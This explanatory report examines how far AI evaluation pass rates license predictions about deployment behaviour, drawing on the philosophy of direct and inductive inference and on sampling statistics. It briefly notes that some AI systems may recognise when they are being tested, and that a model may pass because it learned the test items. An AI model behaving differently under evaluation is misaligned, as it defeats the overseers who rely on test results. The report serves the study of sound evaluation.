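# Inferring how an AI system will behave in deployment from its evaluation pass rate

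## What a pass rate records and what it leaves to infer

An evaluation of an AI system is a set of trials in which testers give the system inputs and score what it does. The main result is usually a pass rate, the share of trials in which they scored the system's behaviour as acceptable. The remainder is the failure rate. Kaur (2026) writes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a model, and that regulators have begun to use the results as their main empirical evidence when making decisions about oversight.

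People who read a pass rate mostly want to know how the system will behave in use. The deployment rate is the share of cases in actual use that would be acceptable by the same scoring standard. People can't yet observe this rate when deciding whether to deploy, so they infer it from the pass rate. This inference is inductive, meaning that its conclusion can be false even if its premises are true. Philosophers and statisticians studied the structure of such inferences long before there were AI systems to evaluate.

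### What counts as a case

An evaluation case is one scored trial. To specify it fully, testers must fix the system build (a particular model with its instructions and surrounding software), the input, the tools and settings available during the trial, and the rule for scoring the system's behaviour as a pass or a failure. Changing any of these makes a different case and sometimes produces a very different result.

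Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example from computer security in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of memory error. The Naptime project then ran the same model in new scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and organises its work. The model now exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. The benchmark measures ability and a safety evaluation measures acceptable conduct, but the results of both depend on the set-up in the same way.

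The scoring rule matters just as much, because a stricter judge that also flags borderline answers produces a higher harm rate from the same outputs. Kaur concludes that a harm rate depends jointly on the model, the procedure for drawing out harmful behaviour, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the way the evaluators sampled their cases, so it is not a property of the model itself.

A pass rate summarizes the results on particular cases. If 990 of 1,000 cases passed, the statement "99% of these cases passed" stays true whatever happens later, and believing it requires trusting only the scoring and the record-keeping. The figure has a margin of error only when someone uses it to estimate results for cases outside the test.

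The population is all the cases a claim is about, fixed by a rule that says which cases belong. "Requests that customers of this bank will type into the assistant next year" is such a rule, while "real-world use" is too vague to be one. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that, for a deployed system, the distribution of conditions in deployment defines the population to which a claim applies. Their main example is automated driving, where a car tested on certain roads and in certain weather has a record for those conditions, and a claim about other roads needs further evidence. They hold that the specification of the domain is part of the claim and that a qualification added later cannot replace it.

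### A running example

Suppose testers give an assistant 1,000 requests and it passes 990 of them. Routine requests make up 800 of the total, and the other 200 require the assistant to use tools, for instance to search a database or send a message.

| Requests | Cases | Passes | Failures | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 798 | 2 | 99.75% |
| Requiring tools | 200 | 192 | 8 | 96% |
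| All | 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 99% |

The assistant will then go into service and receive 100,000 requests.

All the percentages in the table are correct, and they describe the same test. Tool requests make up a fifth of the cases but account for eight of the ten failures, so their failure rate is sixteen times that of routine requests. To estimate how likely the system is to fail on a given future request, we have to choose which class of requests should supply the probability. This is known as the reference class problem. The table also omits how the testers obtained their 1,000 requests and what share of the 100,000 will require tools, both of which are important.

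### Which prediction someone is after

"Will the system behave the same way in use?" can mean at least three things, and a person can reasonably be confident of the answer in one sense without knowing it in another.

Someone may care about the next case or about the deployment rate. A clerk about to hand the assistant one request wants a probability that it will go well. The manager of a complaints department needs to know whether to expect 500 or 1,500 failures among the 100,000 requests, and has little interest in the next request itself.

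Two observers can agree about the next request but disagree about the whole run. One is certain that the deployment pass rate is 99%, while the other thinks it equally likely to be 98.5% or 99.5%. Both give the next request a 99% chance of passing, because the second observer's two possibilities average to 99%. Over a run of 100,000 requests, however, the first expects about 1,000 failures. The second expects either about 500 or about 1,500, and thinks a total near 1,000 is unlikely.

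A third person may want the chance that no serious failure occurs over the entire period of use. In a pass rate, a clumsy refusal and a deleted customer file each count as one failure, so the 10 failures in the example could all be trivial, or one could be serious. Suppose that serious failures occur independently, at a constant rate *q* per request. Then the chance that *N* requests bring none is (1 − *q*)^*N*. Over 100,000 requests, that chance is about 37% if *q* is one in 100,000 and about 90% if *q* is one in a million. Yet a test of 1,000 requests would contain no serious failure about 99.0% of the time at the higher rate and 99.9% of the time at the lower, so a test without serious failures is very weak evidence about which rate is correct.

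The number of uses matters here, though it doesn't for the next case. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with US crash reports, which accumulate as a company's cars drive more miles. The number of crashes can't measure risk without the exposure, which is the number of miles over which the crashes happened.

### Direct, inverse and predictive inference

The standard classification of inferences between samples and populations comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set it out in *On Inductive Logic* (1945) and *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). An urn of coloured balls is enough to explain it.

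Direct inference goes from a population to a sample of it. Suppose an observer knows that 90 of the 100 balls in an urn are white. If she draws one without looking, the probability that it is white is 0.9. If she draws two without replacement, the probability that both are white is 90/100 × 89/99, or about 0.81. Carnap noted that every measure of inductive support gives these values as long as it treats all individuals alike, which makes direct inference the form of inductive inference closest to deduction. Using direct inference to predict the assistant's behavior would require already knowing its deployment rate.

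Inverse inference runs from a sample to the population. This time the observer doesn't know what is in the urn, and she draws 10 balls and finds 9 white. The urn may have held any number of white balls from 9 to 99, and she must work out how probable each number is. The result depends on the count and on how probable she considered each number before she drew. Carnap thought this inference far more important for practical statistics than direct inference, since people usually have figures only for samples. In the assistant's case, the inference runs from 990 passes in 1,000 to an unknown frequency of passes in the population.

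Predictive inference uses one sample to draw conclusions about another that doesn't overlap with it. The observer uses the 10 balls on the table to form an expectation about the next ball, or the next 10. Carnap regarded this as the most important kind of inductive inference and treated inverse inference as a special case of it, in which the second sample is everything left in the urn. Salmon (1957), in *The Predictive Inference*, described first using the observed sample to find the long-run probability, then using that probability to predict the unobserved sample. This is in effect an inverse inference followed by a direct one.

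The running example fits the predictive form best, because the 1,000 tested requests are not among the 100,000 to come. An inverse inference about the assistant needs a population that includes both sets of requests, and anyone making that inference has to argue that a sensible one exists.

Carnap's list also includes inference by analogy, from the traits of one individual to those of a similar one, and universal inference, from a sample to a law without exceptions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*. Universal inference is relevant to anyone who wants no serious failures at all. Carnap imagined an engineer who calls the laws behind his bridge "very reliable". The engineer means that this bridge, or perhaps any bridge he builds in his lifetime, will not be a counter-instance to those laws. He is not betting that they have no counter-instance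 anywhere in space and time. In Carnap's system, support for the next instance approaches 1 as favourable observations accumulate, but support for the exceptionless law shrinks as the number of individuals it covers grows, and is zero for an infinite domain. Later logicians considered the zero a defect and built systems that avoid it. The result for finite domains is less contentious. A claim that 100,000 requests will all go well is much stronger than a claim that the next one will.

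Writers use these terms differently. According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, D. C. Williams and David Stove, two defenders of induction, each used "inverse inference" in his own sense. This report uses the terms as Carnap did.

An observer can generalize from drawn balls to undrawn ones because she has no reason to treat them differently. Exchangeability makes this idea precise. Cases are exchangeable for someone when their order doesn't affect the joint probability she gives them. For three exchangeable requests of which one fails, the sequence pass, pass, fail has the same probability as fail, pass, pass. So if two of them have passed, her probability that the third will pass doesn't depend on which two they were. Carnap required the same thing of his logic and called it symmetry, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* identifies his requirement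 with the condition that the statistician Bruno de Finetti called exchangeability.

Exchangeable cases need not be independent, and we can learn about one case from another only if they are not. If draws are independent with a known probability, drawing a red ball first does not change the probability of red on the second draw. Under the measure that Carnap preferred, the probability of red starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one red ball and 3/4 after two. The draws are still exchangeable, because the probability of a sequence does not depend on its order.

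Carnap thought that writers on probability had nearly always assumed this equal treatment without stating it. They would ask for the probability that "another thing" has a property, given how many observed things had it, without saying which things they meant. That omission is harmless for balls in a well-shaken urn, but Carnap later exempted objects that the observer already knows to have distinctive properties. We know that the tested requests came from testers and that the untested ones will come from users, and some systems may recognise that they are being tested. Calling the 1,000 and the 100,000 exchangeable means judging that no such difference matters for passing, and the count of 990 is not enough to establish that.

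### Inductive arguments in AI safety cases

Some developers and assessors have written down how they reason from tests to use, usually in a safety case, which is a documented argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer templates for safety cases in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Each template links a claim (say, that a model cannot carry out a certain attack) to evidence such as test results through an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. In aviation or nuclear power, they write, this argument is typically deductive, where engineers build to a specification, break the top claim into claims about components, and verify each. Developers of AI systems discover much of what a model can do only after training, and often have no settled ground truth to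 check it against, so they rely more on induction and statistical inference.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reconstructs the workflow behind the safety plans that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by then. Evaluators list ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for those harms, and try to get the model to perform them. If the model succeeds, the developer takes some precaution, such as withholding it. If the model fails, the developer infers that it is unlikely to have the dangerous ability and so is safe to deploy. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want developers to state and defend the assumptions behind this inductive step. They argue that if nobody can justify those assumptions, it is not appropriate to infer anything about the model's capabilities beyond the specific tests.

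Evaluations of conduct rely on a similar step. According to the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, alignment evaluations depend on simulated scenarios realistic enough that a model's behaviour in them indicates how it would behave in similar deployment situations.

In a preprint from the research arm of a security company, Kaur describes safety evaluation as an inference from observed test performance to behaviour under conditions the test did not include. Kaur also gives the most explicit list of requirements for this inference. Statistical sufficiency means that the sample is large enough to separate a real difference from sampling noise. Distributional validity means that the test inputs represent the inputs in deployment. Structural generalisation means that good results extend beyond the particular test items, so that a pass is evidence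 of a lasting property of the system rather than evidence that it learned to pass the test.

The first requirement is that 1,000 requests are enough, which depends on what someone wants to predict about the assistant and how rare its failures are. The second concerns where the 1,000 requests came from and how closely they match the 100,000. The third would fail if, for example, the assistant had been trained on those same requests and had done well on them for that reason. Its 990 passes would then be a poor guide even to new requests of the same kind.

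## From a known frequency to one case

Direct inference about a single case is also known as the statistical syllogism. It has three premises:

1. A share *r* of the *F*s are *G*.
2. This case is an *F*.
3. The reasoner knows nothing else about the case that bears on whether it is a *G*.

The conclusion is that, for this reasoner, the case has probability *r* of being a *G*. Logicians call the first line the major premise and the second the minor premise.

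Suppose an auditor has the transcripts of the 1,000 test requests from the running example and knows that 990 passed. She picks one at random and, before reading it, asks how likely it is to be a pass. She knows only that it is one of the 1,000, so the answer is 99%. Insurers, weather forecasters and doctors all use this kind of reasoning, as Thorn notes in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, although the term "direct inference" is rare.

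The first two premises are about the file, and the third is about the auditor. A colleague who has already read the transcript and seen the assistant message the wrong customer will put the probability of a pass near zero. Neither has made a mistake, because the conclusion depends on what each of them knows.

In *Probable Probabilities* (2007), the philosopher John Pollock distinguishes the general probability for a kind of thing from the probability for a single case. He imagines a make of car called the Xian and calculates a 9% general probability that a Xian has defective door locks. If a mechanic examines one Xian and finds its lock broken, the probability for that car becomes 1, but the general probability stays at 9%. An owner deciding whether to trust her locks needs the probability for her own car, which she gets from the general one by direct inference.

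### What defeats the inference

New information can undo a direct inference without changing the known frequency. Pollock called such reasoning defeasible and the information that undoes it a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false, while an undercutting defeater only removes the support for it. In an example from Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, someone has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells him that some are not, which rebuts the conclusion. If a reliable friend says that Herbert is incompetent, this undercuts the reason for believing Herbert, though he could still be right by accident.

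For the auditor, a customer's complaint about the exchange in the transcript would be a rebutting defeater, and learning that the request required tools would be an undercutting one. Only 192 of the 200 tool requests passed, so she can't keep using 99%, but she can make a new inference from 96%. Pollock calls this subproperty defeat. In his version, only a lower frequency defeats the inference, because his syllogism concludes outright that the case is a *G*, and a higher frequency would strengthen that conclusion. An auditor who wants an exact probability has to adjust in both directions, so if she learns that the request was routine, she should move from 99% to 99.75%.

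Information about how a case was selected can matter just as much. Suppose a colleague leaves the transcript on the auditor's desk with the note "Have a look at this one." She knows enough to distrust 99%, but she has no other figure to use because nobody has counted how many of the transcripts that colleagues pass around are failures. People who read AI evaluations are often in her position, because testers tend to choose requests for a reason.

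Without the third premise, the syllogism can produce contradictions. Suppes, in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, describes Jones, a man between fifty and sixty. The survival rate for that age band gives one probability that he will live another fifteen years. But Jones also belongs to an age band that starts at fifty-five, and its survival rate can give a different probability. The usual remedy is to require a person to use everything she knows about Jones, though she will need further rules when the classes he belongs to have conflicting frequencies.

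Moving from a high probability to an outright belief also creates a problem. The auditor has a strong reason to believe that each of the 1,000 transcripts passed. If she believed this of every one, she would have to conclude that they all passed, but she knows that ten failed. This is a version of Kyburg's lottery paradox, in which each of a million tickets will almost certainly lose although one must win. Pollock's answer is that the arguments about the individual tickets defeat one another, so we may conclude that a given ticket is very unlikely to win, but not that it will lose. Likewise, the auditor should conclude only that a given transcript has a 99% probability of having passed.

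### Frequencies or chances

Philosophers disagree about what the major premise has to be. Henry Kyburg held that every probability rests on known frequencies. According to *Evidential Probability* (Kyburg and Teng, 2009), his theory requires that probabilities reflect frequencies in the world and that the probability of a specific event depend on everything we know about it.

Some events seem to have no frequency, such as the assistant passing its first request on its first day. Kyburg answered this objection in *Knowledge and Uncertainty* (2013), which went online after his death. He argued that statements we know to have the same truth value have the same probability, and that any group of such statements includes one we can match to a frequency. For example, we know that the assistant will pass its first request if and only if the first entry in the service log is a pass. Log entries form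 a class, and we may have figures for how often they are passes.

Kyburg allowed these figures to be ranges. A person might be practically certain only that between 98% and 99.5% of requests pass. Then the probability that the next request passes is that whole interval. He also thought that the right reference class depends "formally and objectively" on what the person knows, so two people with the same knowledge should reach the same answer.

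Isaac Levi, Kyburg's friend and frequent opponent, thought that direct inference must start from knowledge of chances. Such a chance belongs to a physical set-up, such as a coin and the way someone tosses it. Levi considered an account of direct inference fundamental to understanding what chance is (Mellor, 2010, *Levi's Chances*).

In *Kyburg on Random Designators* (1983), Levi considers a coin that he tosses at a certain time in room 728 of Philosophy Hall. An observer who knows all this needs the chance of heads when Levi tosses that coin at that time in that room, because this is the most specific description she knows to be true. Most people would use the chance of heads when someone tosses the coin, which assumes that the time, the room and the tosser make no difference. Levi says that this is a substantive assumption about chances, and that a rule of method can't justify it.

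People can easily overlook the same assumption when they discuss AI systems. Suppose a clerk knows that the next request will come from a customer writing in Welsh on a Sunday evening. If he relies on the assistant's pass rate for requests in general, he is assuming that neither the language nor the day affects whether it passes. The language might affect this, though the day probably doesn't.

The dispute between Kyburg and Levi centred on an example about a Swede named Petersen. In Kyburg's *Levi, Petersen, and Direct Inference* (1983), we know that 90% of Swedes are Protestants, so if someone draws Petersen at random from among Swedes, the chance that he is a Protestant is 0.9. Kyburg argued that applying this principle in every case gives trivial results, with probabilities that could lie anywhere in a wide interval such as 0 to 1. If the principle applies only sometimes, we need to know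 when. A similar problem could arise with requests to an assistant, because a full description of any request fits few others, perhaps none, and nobody knows the chance of a pass for a request of exactly that description.

Pollock built on Kyburg's theory, but he defines a general probability as a proportion among all physically possible cases, not just actual ones. He points out that a coin can be fair even if someone tosses it once and then destroys it, although the frequency of heads will be either 0 or 1. His definition seems right for software too, since a build that a company withdraws after a single request may still have been reliable.

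The basic rule of direct inference is to use the narrowest class for which the general probability is known. Pollock traces this rule to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach and treats its result as defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn it. He also restricts the statistical syllogism to "projectible" properties, roughly those from which it is reasonable to generalise, but he admits that nobody has a good analysis of what makes a property projectible.

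For a random draw from the file, all three accounts give 99%. Their answers seem to differ if the auditor finds a transcript on her desk and doesn't know how it got there. Kyburg and Pollock could still let her use 99%, because she knows of no narrower class with a different frequency. Levi would want to know the chance that whatever process put the transcript there would deliver a passing one. That requirement is demanding in everyday life, but it seems reasonable for AI evaluations, where the process that produces the requests is often the main thing in doubt.

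### Credence and known chance

Bayesians treat probability as a person's degree of belief, or credence, which she revises with new evidence. The best-known Bayesian version of direct inference comes from the philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). He introduces it with a coin that someone will toss at noon. If a person is sure the chance of heads is 50% and knows nothing else relevant, her credence in heads should be 50%.

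Lewis then adds evidence that seems to favour heads. The coin's centre of mass is off-centre, it has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, and duplicates have landed heads about 90% of the time over thousands of tosses. The person is still sure that the chance of heads this time is 50%. Lewis says her credence in heads should still be 50%, because the earlier tosses are relevant to the next one only as evidence about the chance, and she is already certain of the chance. He accepts that her certainty may be unreasonable, but thinks we can still ask what she should believe about the toss given that certainty.

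In the next question it is afternoon. A fairly reliable witness says that the noon toss was one of ten, and that nine of them landed heads. Her credence in heads should now be far above 50%, even though the chance just before noon was 50%. The report tells her something about the outcome itself, and Lewis calls such evidence inadmissible. He puts the general rule, which he named the Principal Principle, like this:

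*C*(*A* | *XE*) = *x*

Here *C* is a reasonable initial credence function, *A* is the outcome, and *X* is the proposition that the chance of *A* at a certain time is *x*. *E* is any evidence that is admissible at that time and compatible with *X*. A known chance determines a person's credence unless they also have more direct information about the outcome.

If the person is unsure of the chance, she averages the possible chances, weighting each by her credence in it. In Lewis's example she has 27% credence that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Her credence in heads should be 0.27 × 50% + 0.22 × 35% + 0.51 × 80% = 62%. The observer who thought the assistant equally likely to pass 98.5% or 99.5% of requests arrived at 99% for the next request in the same way.

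Lewis also notes that chances change over time. Someone entering a labyrinth at 11:00 may have a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. If she wanders into a bad region, her chance may fall to 26% by 11:30, and it may then rise to 78% by 11:45 if her luck improves. A pass rate for long tasks resembles the 42%, because it applies before the task starts. An operator who sees the assistant make a serious error halfway through a task should stop relying on the pass rate for that task.

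### When a good sample should not raise expectations

Whether 990 passes in 1,000 should make someone more confident about an untested request depends on what she knew before the test.

Imagine a closed suite of 10,000 items on which the assistant always gives the same result for the same item. An earlier run of the whole suite produced exactly 9,800 passes, but nobody kept the results for individual items. A tester now reruns 1,000 items at random, and 990 of them pass. Before the rerun, each item had a 98% probability of passing. Subtraction gives the figure for the items she has not rerun:

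(9,800 − 990) / (10,000 − 1,000) = 8,810 / 9,000 ≈ 97.9%

The good result slightly lowers the probability that each remaining item passes. A sample of 1,000 would contain 980 passes on average, and this one contained ten more, which leaves ten fewer for the rest. If only 970 had passed, the pass rate among the remaining items would be 8,830/9,000, or about 98.1%.

This calculation is also a direct inference. The tester knows that the item she is asking about is one of the 9,000 she has not rerun, and knows the frequency of passes among them. The 98% for the whole suite is now out of date for that item, and the 99% describes a set that doesn't include it.

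Now suppose the frequency comes from a known, stable chance. To test its monitoring software, a company builds a deliberately faulty version of the assistant. For each request, a random number generator has a 2% chance of calling a broken module, which always causes a failure. All other requests pass, and the testers know how the system works. If 990 of the first 1,000 requests pass, the probability that the next one passes is still exactly 98%, because each draw is independent of the earlier ones. A very large closed suite gives almost the same result. If 98% of its 10 million items are known to pass, and 990 of the first 1,000 items run do pass, the pass rate among the rest is 97.9999%.

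Normally, a good sample raises our expectations because it is evidence that passes are common. If we already know how common they are, the number of passes in the sample adds nothing to that knowledge. But for someone who starts without it, Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for predicting the next case, would give a 98.9% probability of another pass after the same 990 passes.

The sample may still be informative in other ways. If eight of the ten failures involved tools, 97.9% may be too high for a tool request that the tester has not rerun. The result could also make her doubt the earlier total. If the suite really contains 200 failures, a random sample of 1,000 would include ten or fewer of them less than 1% of the time. She might reasonably wonder whether someone miscounted or the build has changed. Once she is unsure that 9,800 is the right total, the 990 passes become evidence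 about the frequency again.

### Why the pass rate can't simply be the major premise

Suppose an evaluator who has only the test results wants the probability that the assistant will pass tomorrow's first request. She knows that 99% of the tested requests passed, but tomorrow's request is not one of them. She would need to know that 99% of the requests the assistant will receive in use will pass, and she doesn't. The argument seems to work only if she says "99% of requests pass" without noticing that she is using "requests" to mean both the tested requests and those the assistant will receive in use.

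A customer's request is a new case even if it matches a test request word for word. Language models often generate answers with some randomness, so the assistant may fail a request it passed in testing.

Putting tomorrow's request in a class with the 1,000 tested ones does not fix the argument. Tomorrow's request would certainly belong to that class, and the frequency would be about 98.9% or 99.0%, since either 990 or 991 of the 1,001 requests pass. But the same method would give the same probability for a request in a language that the assistant had never encountered, or even for a request to a different assistant. The evaluator also knows that tomorrow's request is the only member of the class nobody has tested, which gives her a reason to set it apart. Lewis's listener had no similar reason to set the noon toss apart, because the witness did not say which of the ten tosses landed tails.

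The evaluator therefore has to learn something about future requests before she can use direct inference. On Kyburg's account, she could establish with practical certainty that the deployment rate lies within some interval. Levi would require her to know the chance of passing under the conditions of use. On Lewis's account, she could average over the chances she considers possible, but she would still have to decide how probable each one is given the 990 passes.

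In some situations this gap is small. A bank could have the assistant write answers to 1,000 standard questions, score them all, and then send customers only those stored answers, so that the test covers everything customers receive. If 990 of the answers were acceptable, a customer would have a 99% chance of getting an acceptable one, as long as customers ask the ten badly answered questions as often as the others.

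Long production logs of the same build are a more common example. Suppose the assistant answered 5 million requests in the past month, and reviewers scored all of them by the same rule and passed 4.95 million. If the requests are independent, the standard error of this 99% pass rate is less than 0.005 percentage points. The requests also came from the kind of customers who will write tomorrow, but the evaluator still has to assume that tomorrow will be like the past month.

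Pollock calls this sort of assumption temporal projection. In *Defeasible Reasoning* he describes a person in a courtyard between two clock towers, who reads 2:45 on one clock, turns around, and reads 2:45 on the other. When she says the clocks agree, she assumes the first didn't change much while she was turning. Pollock thinks induction alone can't justify such assumptions. To learn from experience that things tend to keep their properties, we have to recognise the same things later, and we do that partly by their properties.

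The assumption holds only by default, and many things could overturn it for the assistant. The company might release a new build or give the assistant new tools, a different group of customers might start using it, or an attacker might find a weakness. The log also has to record failures properly. If the company counted as failures only the exchanges customers complained about, it wouldn't know the true pass rate even for the past month.

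## The argument that most large samples resemble their population

An evaluator who wants to predict how a system will handle tomorrow's requests doesn't know what share of them it will pass. The philosopher Donald Williams thought direct inference could still work in such cases. In *The Ground of Induction* (1947) he applied it to whole samples, because we can calculate how often a large sample resembles its population without knowing anything about that population. David Stove developed the argument in *The Rationality of Induction* (1986). Both were answering David Hume's argument that no reasoning can justify the step from observed to unobserved cases without being circular.

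The argument is a statistical syllogism:

1. Most large samples match their population.
2. This is a large sample.
3. So this sample probably matches its population.

A sample matches when its share of passes, or of whatever else we are counting, is close to the population's share. To see why the first premise is true, suppose a share *p* of a population passes and we consider all the samples of size *n* that someone could take from it. The pass rates of these samples centre on *p*, with a standard deviation of about

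√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard deviation is largest when *p* is 50%. For samples of 1,000 it is then 1.58 percentage points, and about 95% of the samples lie within 1.96 standard deviations, or 3.1 points, of *p*. About 95% lie within 1.9 points when *p* is 90%, and within 0.6 points when it is 99%. So about 95% or more of samples of 1,000 come within 3.1 points of the population's share, whatever that share is, and the size of the population hardly affects this.

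Stove's own figures, as set out in *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism*, are more cautious. He claims that at least 99% of samples of 250,000 come within one percentage point of the population's share. Chebyshev's inequality, a crude bound that holds for any distribution, gives exactly this result. In practice, samples of about 16,600 would be enough.

For the assistant in the running example, the population is the 1,000 tested requests plus the 100,000 to come. The number of ways to choose 1,000 of these 101,000 requests has more than 2,400 digits. Williams called the collection of all these possible samples the hyper-population. Whatever share of the 101,000 requests would pass, at least about 95% of the possible samples have a pass rate within 3.1 percentage points of it. The tested requests are one of these samples, with a pass rate of 99%, so Williams would conclude that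 the overall pass rate is probably at least 95.9%.

Campbell and Franklin (2004), in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, defend this reasoning and compare it to drawing a ball from a barrel of 100, 99 of them red. Just as we expect a red ball because most of the balls are red, we should expect a sample to match its population because most samples do. They add that if a sample is close to its population, the population is also close to the sample, so Williams did not need to invert the reasoning from population to sample, as Bernoulli, Laplace and Carnap thought necessary.

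### Confidence intervals

The 3.1-point margin is wide because it has to cover a population in which half the requests pass. The width of a confidence interval depends on the observed result. For 10 failures in 1,000, the standard "exact" 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0.48% to 1.83%. A test would produce ten or more failures only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 0.48%, and ten or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 1.83%. Over 100,000 requests, these limits correspond to about 480 and 1,830 failures.

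The 95% describes the method, which gives an interval containing the true failure rate for at least 95% of samples, whatever that rate is. Most readers of an evaluation want to draw a conclusion about the particular interval it reports. They reason that at least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate, that this is one such interval, and that it therefore probably contains the true rate. This is the Williams-Stove argument with "contains the true rate" in place of "matches its population", so any weakness in that argument also affects the usual reading of a confidence interval.

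When a test finds no failures, people mostly want an upper limit on the failure rate, *q*. The chance that *n* independent cases all pass is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 passes with no failures, the limit is about 0.3%.

| Cases, all passed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 100,000 requests at that rate |
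|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 13,900 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |

The rule shows that ruling out rare failures by counting takes many test cases. Testers would need about 300,000 cases without a serious failure to bring the limit for serious failures down to one in 100,000 requests.

### Maher's objection

Suppose one in ten of the assistants a company builds has a failure rate of 1%, and the rest have a failure rate of 5%. A tester gives a new assistant 50 requests and counts the sample as matching if the failure rate in the sample is within 3 percentage points of the assistant's true rate.

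Most samples match their population. If a build fails 1% of the time, a sample matches when it has no more than two failures, and 99% of samples do. If a build fails 5% of the time, a sample matches when it has one to four failures, and 82% do. The tester can therefore say, before seeing any results, that her sample will probably match.

Then all 50 requests pass. A failure rate of zero is within 3 points of 1% but not of 5%, so the sample matches only if her build is a good one. If 10,000 builds went through the same test, about 605 of the 1,000 good ones would pass every request, and so would about 692 of the 9,000 others. Good builds would therefore make up 605 of the 1,297 that passed, or about 47%. So the probability that her sample matches is about 47%, even though, for either kind of build, at least 82% of samples match.

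About 84% of the samples across all 10,000 builds match, including 89% of those with at least one failure, so a tester who always assumed a match would usually be right. But she would be wrong more than half the time when the test found no failures, and people are especially likely to rely on that result.

Patrick Maher attacked this last step of the Williams-Stove argument in *The Hole in the Ground of Induction* (1996). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his objection resembles a point Ian Hacking had made about Bernoulli's theorem, the result behind the first premise. "Highly probable" can mean that a method is usually right or that its conclusion is credible in each use. Bernoulli's theorem supports only the first meaning, but Williams goes on to use the second.

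The problem is that direct inference requires the reasoner to know nothing else relevant about the case. Once the tester has her results, she knows that her sample of 50 contains no failures. Samples of 50 without failures are a narrower class than samples of 50, and a different share of them match the population. Anyone who uses a sample to estimate a population knows the sample's pass rate, and so always has some information that could bear on whether the sample matches.

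The closed suite from the previous section, where the tester knows that exactly 2% of the items fail, is an extreme case. Her rerun of 1,000 items produced ten failures, so the 95% interval has an upper limit of 1.83%. She can be certain that it misses the true rate. A small share of samples must produce intervals that miss even when the method is sound, and she can tell that hers is one of them.

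A defender of Williams can accept both examples and reply that they add information that defeats the inference in those cases. Campbell and Franklin's version of the argument applies only when we have no reason to think the sample is unrepresentative. A tester who knows that nine in ten builds fail 5% of the time has such a reason when she sees 50 passes and no failures.

This reply protects the argument but limits what it can show. To judge whether a result is suspicious, the tester needs some view of how probable the different failure rates were before the test. If she initially considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, ten failures in 1,000 would make it about 96% probable that the true rate lies in the exact interval, so the usual reading would be nearly correct for her. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* reports that many people have suspected the Williams-Stove argument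 of relying on an unacknowledged assumption of this kind. The suspicion seems right insofar as the argument is meant to give a probability for a particular sample. The assumption often makes little difference with 1,000 cases and no strong earlier evidence, but it can make a large difference with 50 cases or with good evidence about earlier builds.

### Does the sample have to be random?

Most critics of Williams and Stove made a different objection, that the argument works only if every possible sample is equally likely to be drawn. Alice Ambrose and Frederick Will raised it when reviewing Williams in 1948, and Marcus Giaquinto raised it against Stove's book in 1987. Suppose, Giaquinto wrote, that many ravens are not black but live in remote places and are hard to spot. Most possible large samples of ravens would still resemble the population, but the samples that people actually collect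 would contain too many black ones.

Campbell and Franklin reply that we can infer from a sample if we have no reason to think it biased, even if we don't know that it is unbiased. They imagine using a dog to fetch a ball from the barrel in which 99 of the 100 balls are red. If we know that someone has trained the dog to avoid red balls, we shouldn't expect a red one. If we know nothing about its training, we should expect a red ball, even though someone might have trained the dog to avoid them. Williams called the critics' demand "extortionate and self-contradictory", because we would already have to know the population to know that a sample matches it.

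They also argue from parity. Someone who insists on random sampling must reason that most large random samples match their population, that this is a large random sample, and that it therefore probably matches. They say that if this argument is good, it should remain good when "random" is deleted from both premises, because most large samples match too.

Both arguments have the same form, and both may be reasonable to someone who knows nothing about how the sample was collected. But if a random number generator picked 1,000 requests from a complete log, learning which requests came from which customers gives no reason to think the draw favoured passes, whereas if a colleague picked them by some unknown method, learning the method could overturn the conclusion. Random selection protects the inference against facts the evaluator hasn't discovered yet, which is valuable when other people will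 rely on her result. A sample can be representative without random selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* notes that inferences from a representative sample may be reliable even if no genuine chance was involved in choosing it, but it is hard to know in advance that a sample chosen this way is representative.

*An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* tries to find the weakest condition that would make the argument sound. In one example, an urn contains 999 white balls and one black ball, with a partition separating the black ball from the rest, and a person knows she is about to draw from the black ball's side. She is certain to draw the black ball even though almost all the balls in the urn are white. Stove's argument therefore needs an extra condition, and it is enough if she has excellent reasons to think she is as likely to draw any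 particular black ball as any particular white one.

That condition is less demanding than random drawing. Suppose someone fills a tube with 100 white balls in single file, draws a number from a hat, and paints the ball in that position black. A second person who takes the ball at the end knows its position in advance, but there is still a 99% chance that it is white. This answers critics who thought that we can never generalise about the future because no sample can include future cases. Testing only the earliest requests is harmless if when they arrived has nothing to do with whether they are representative.

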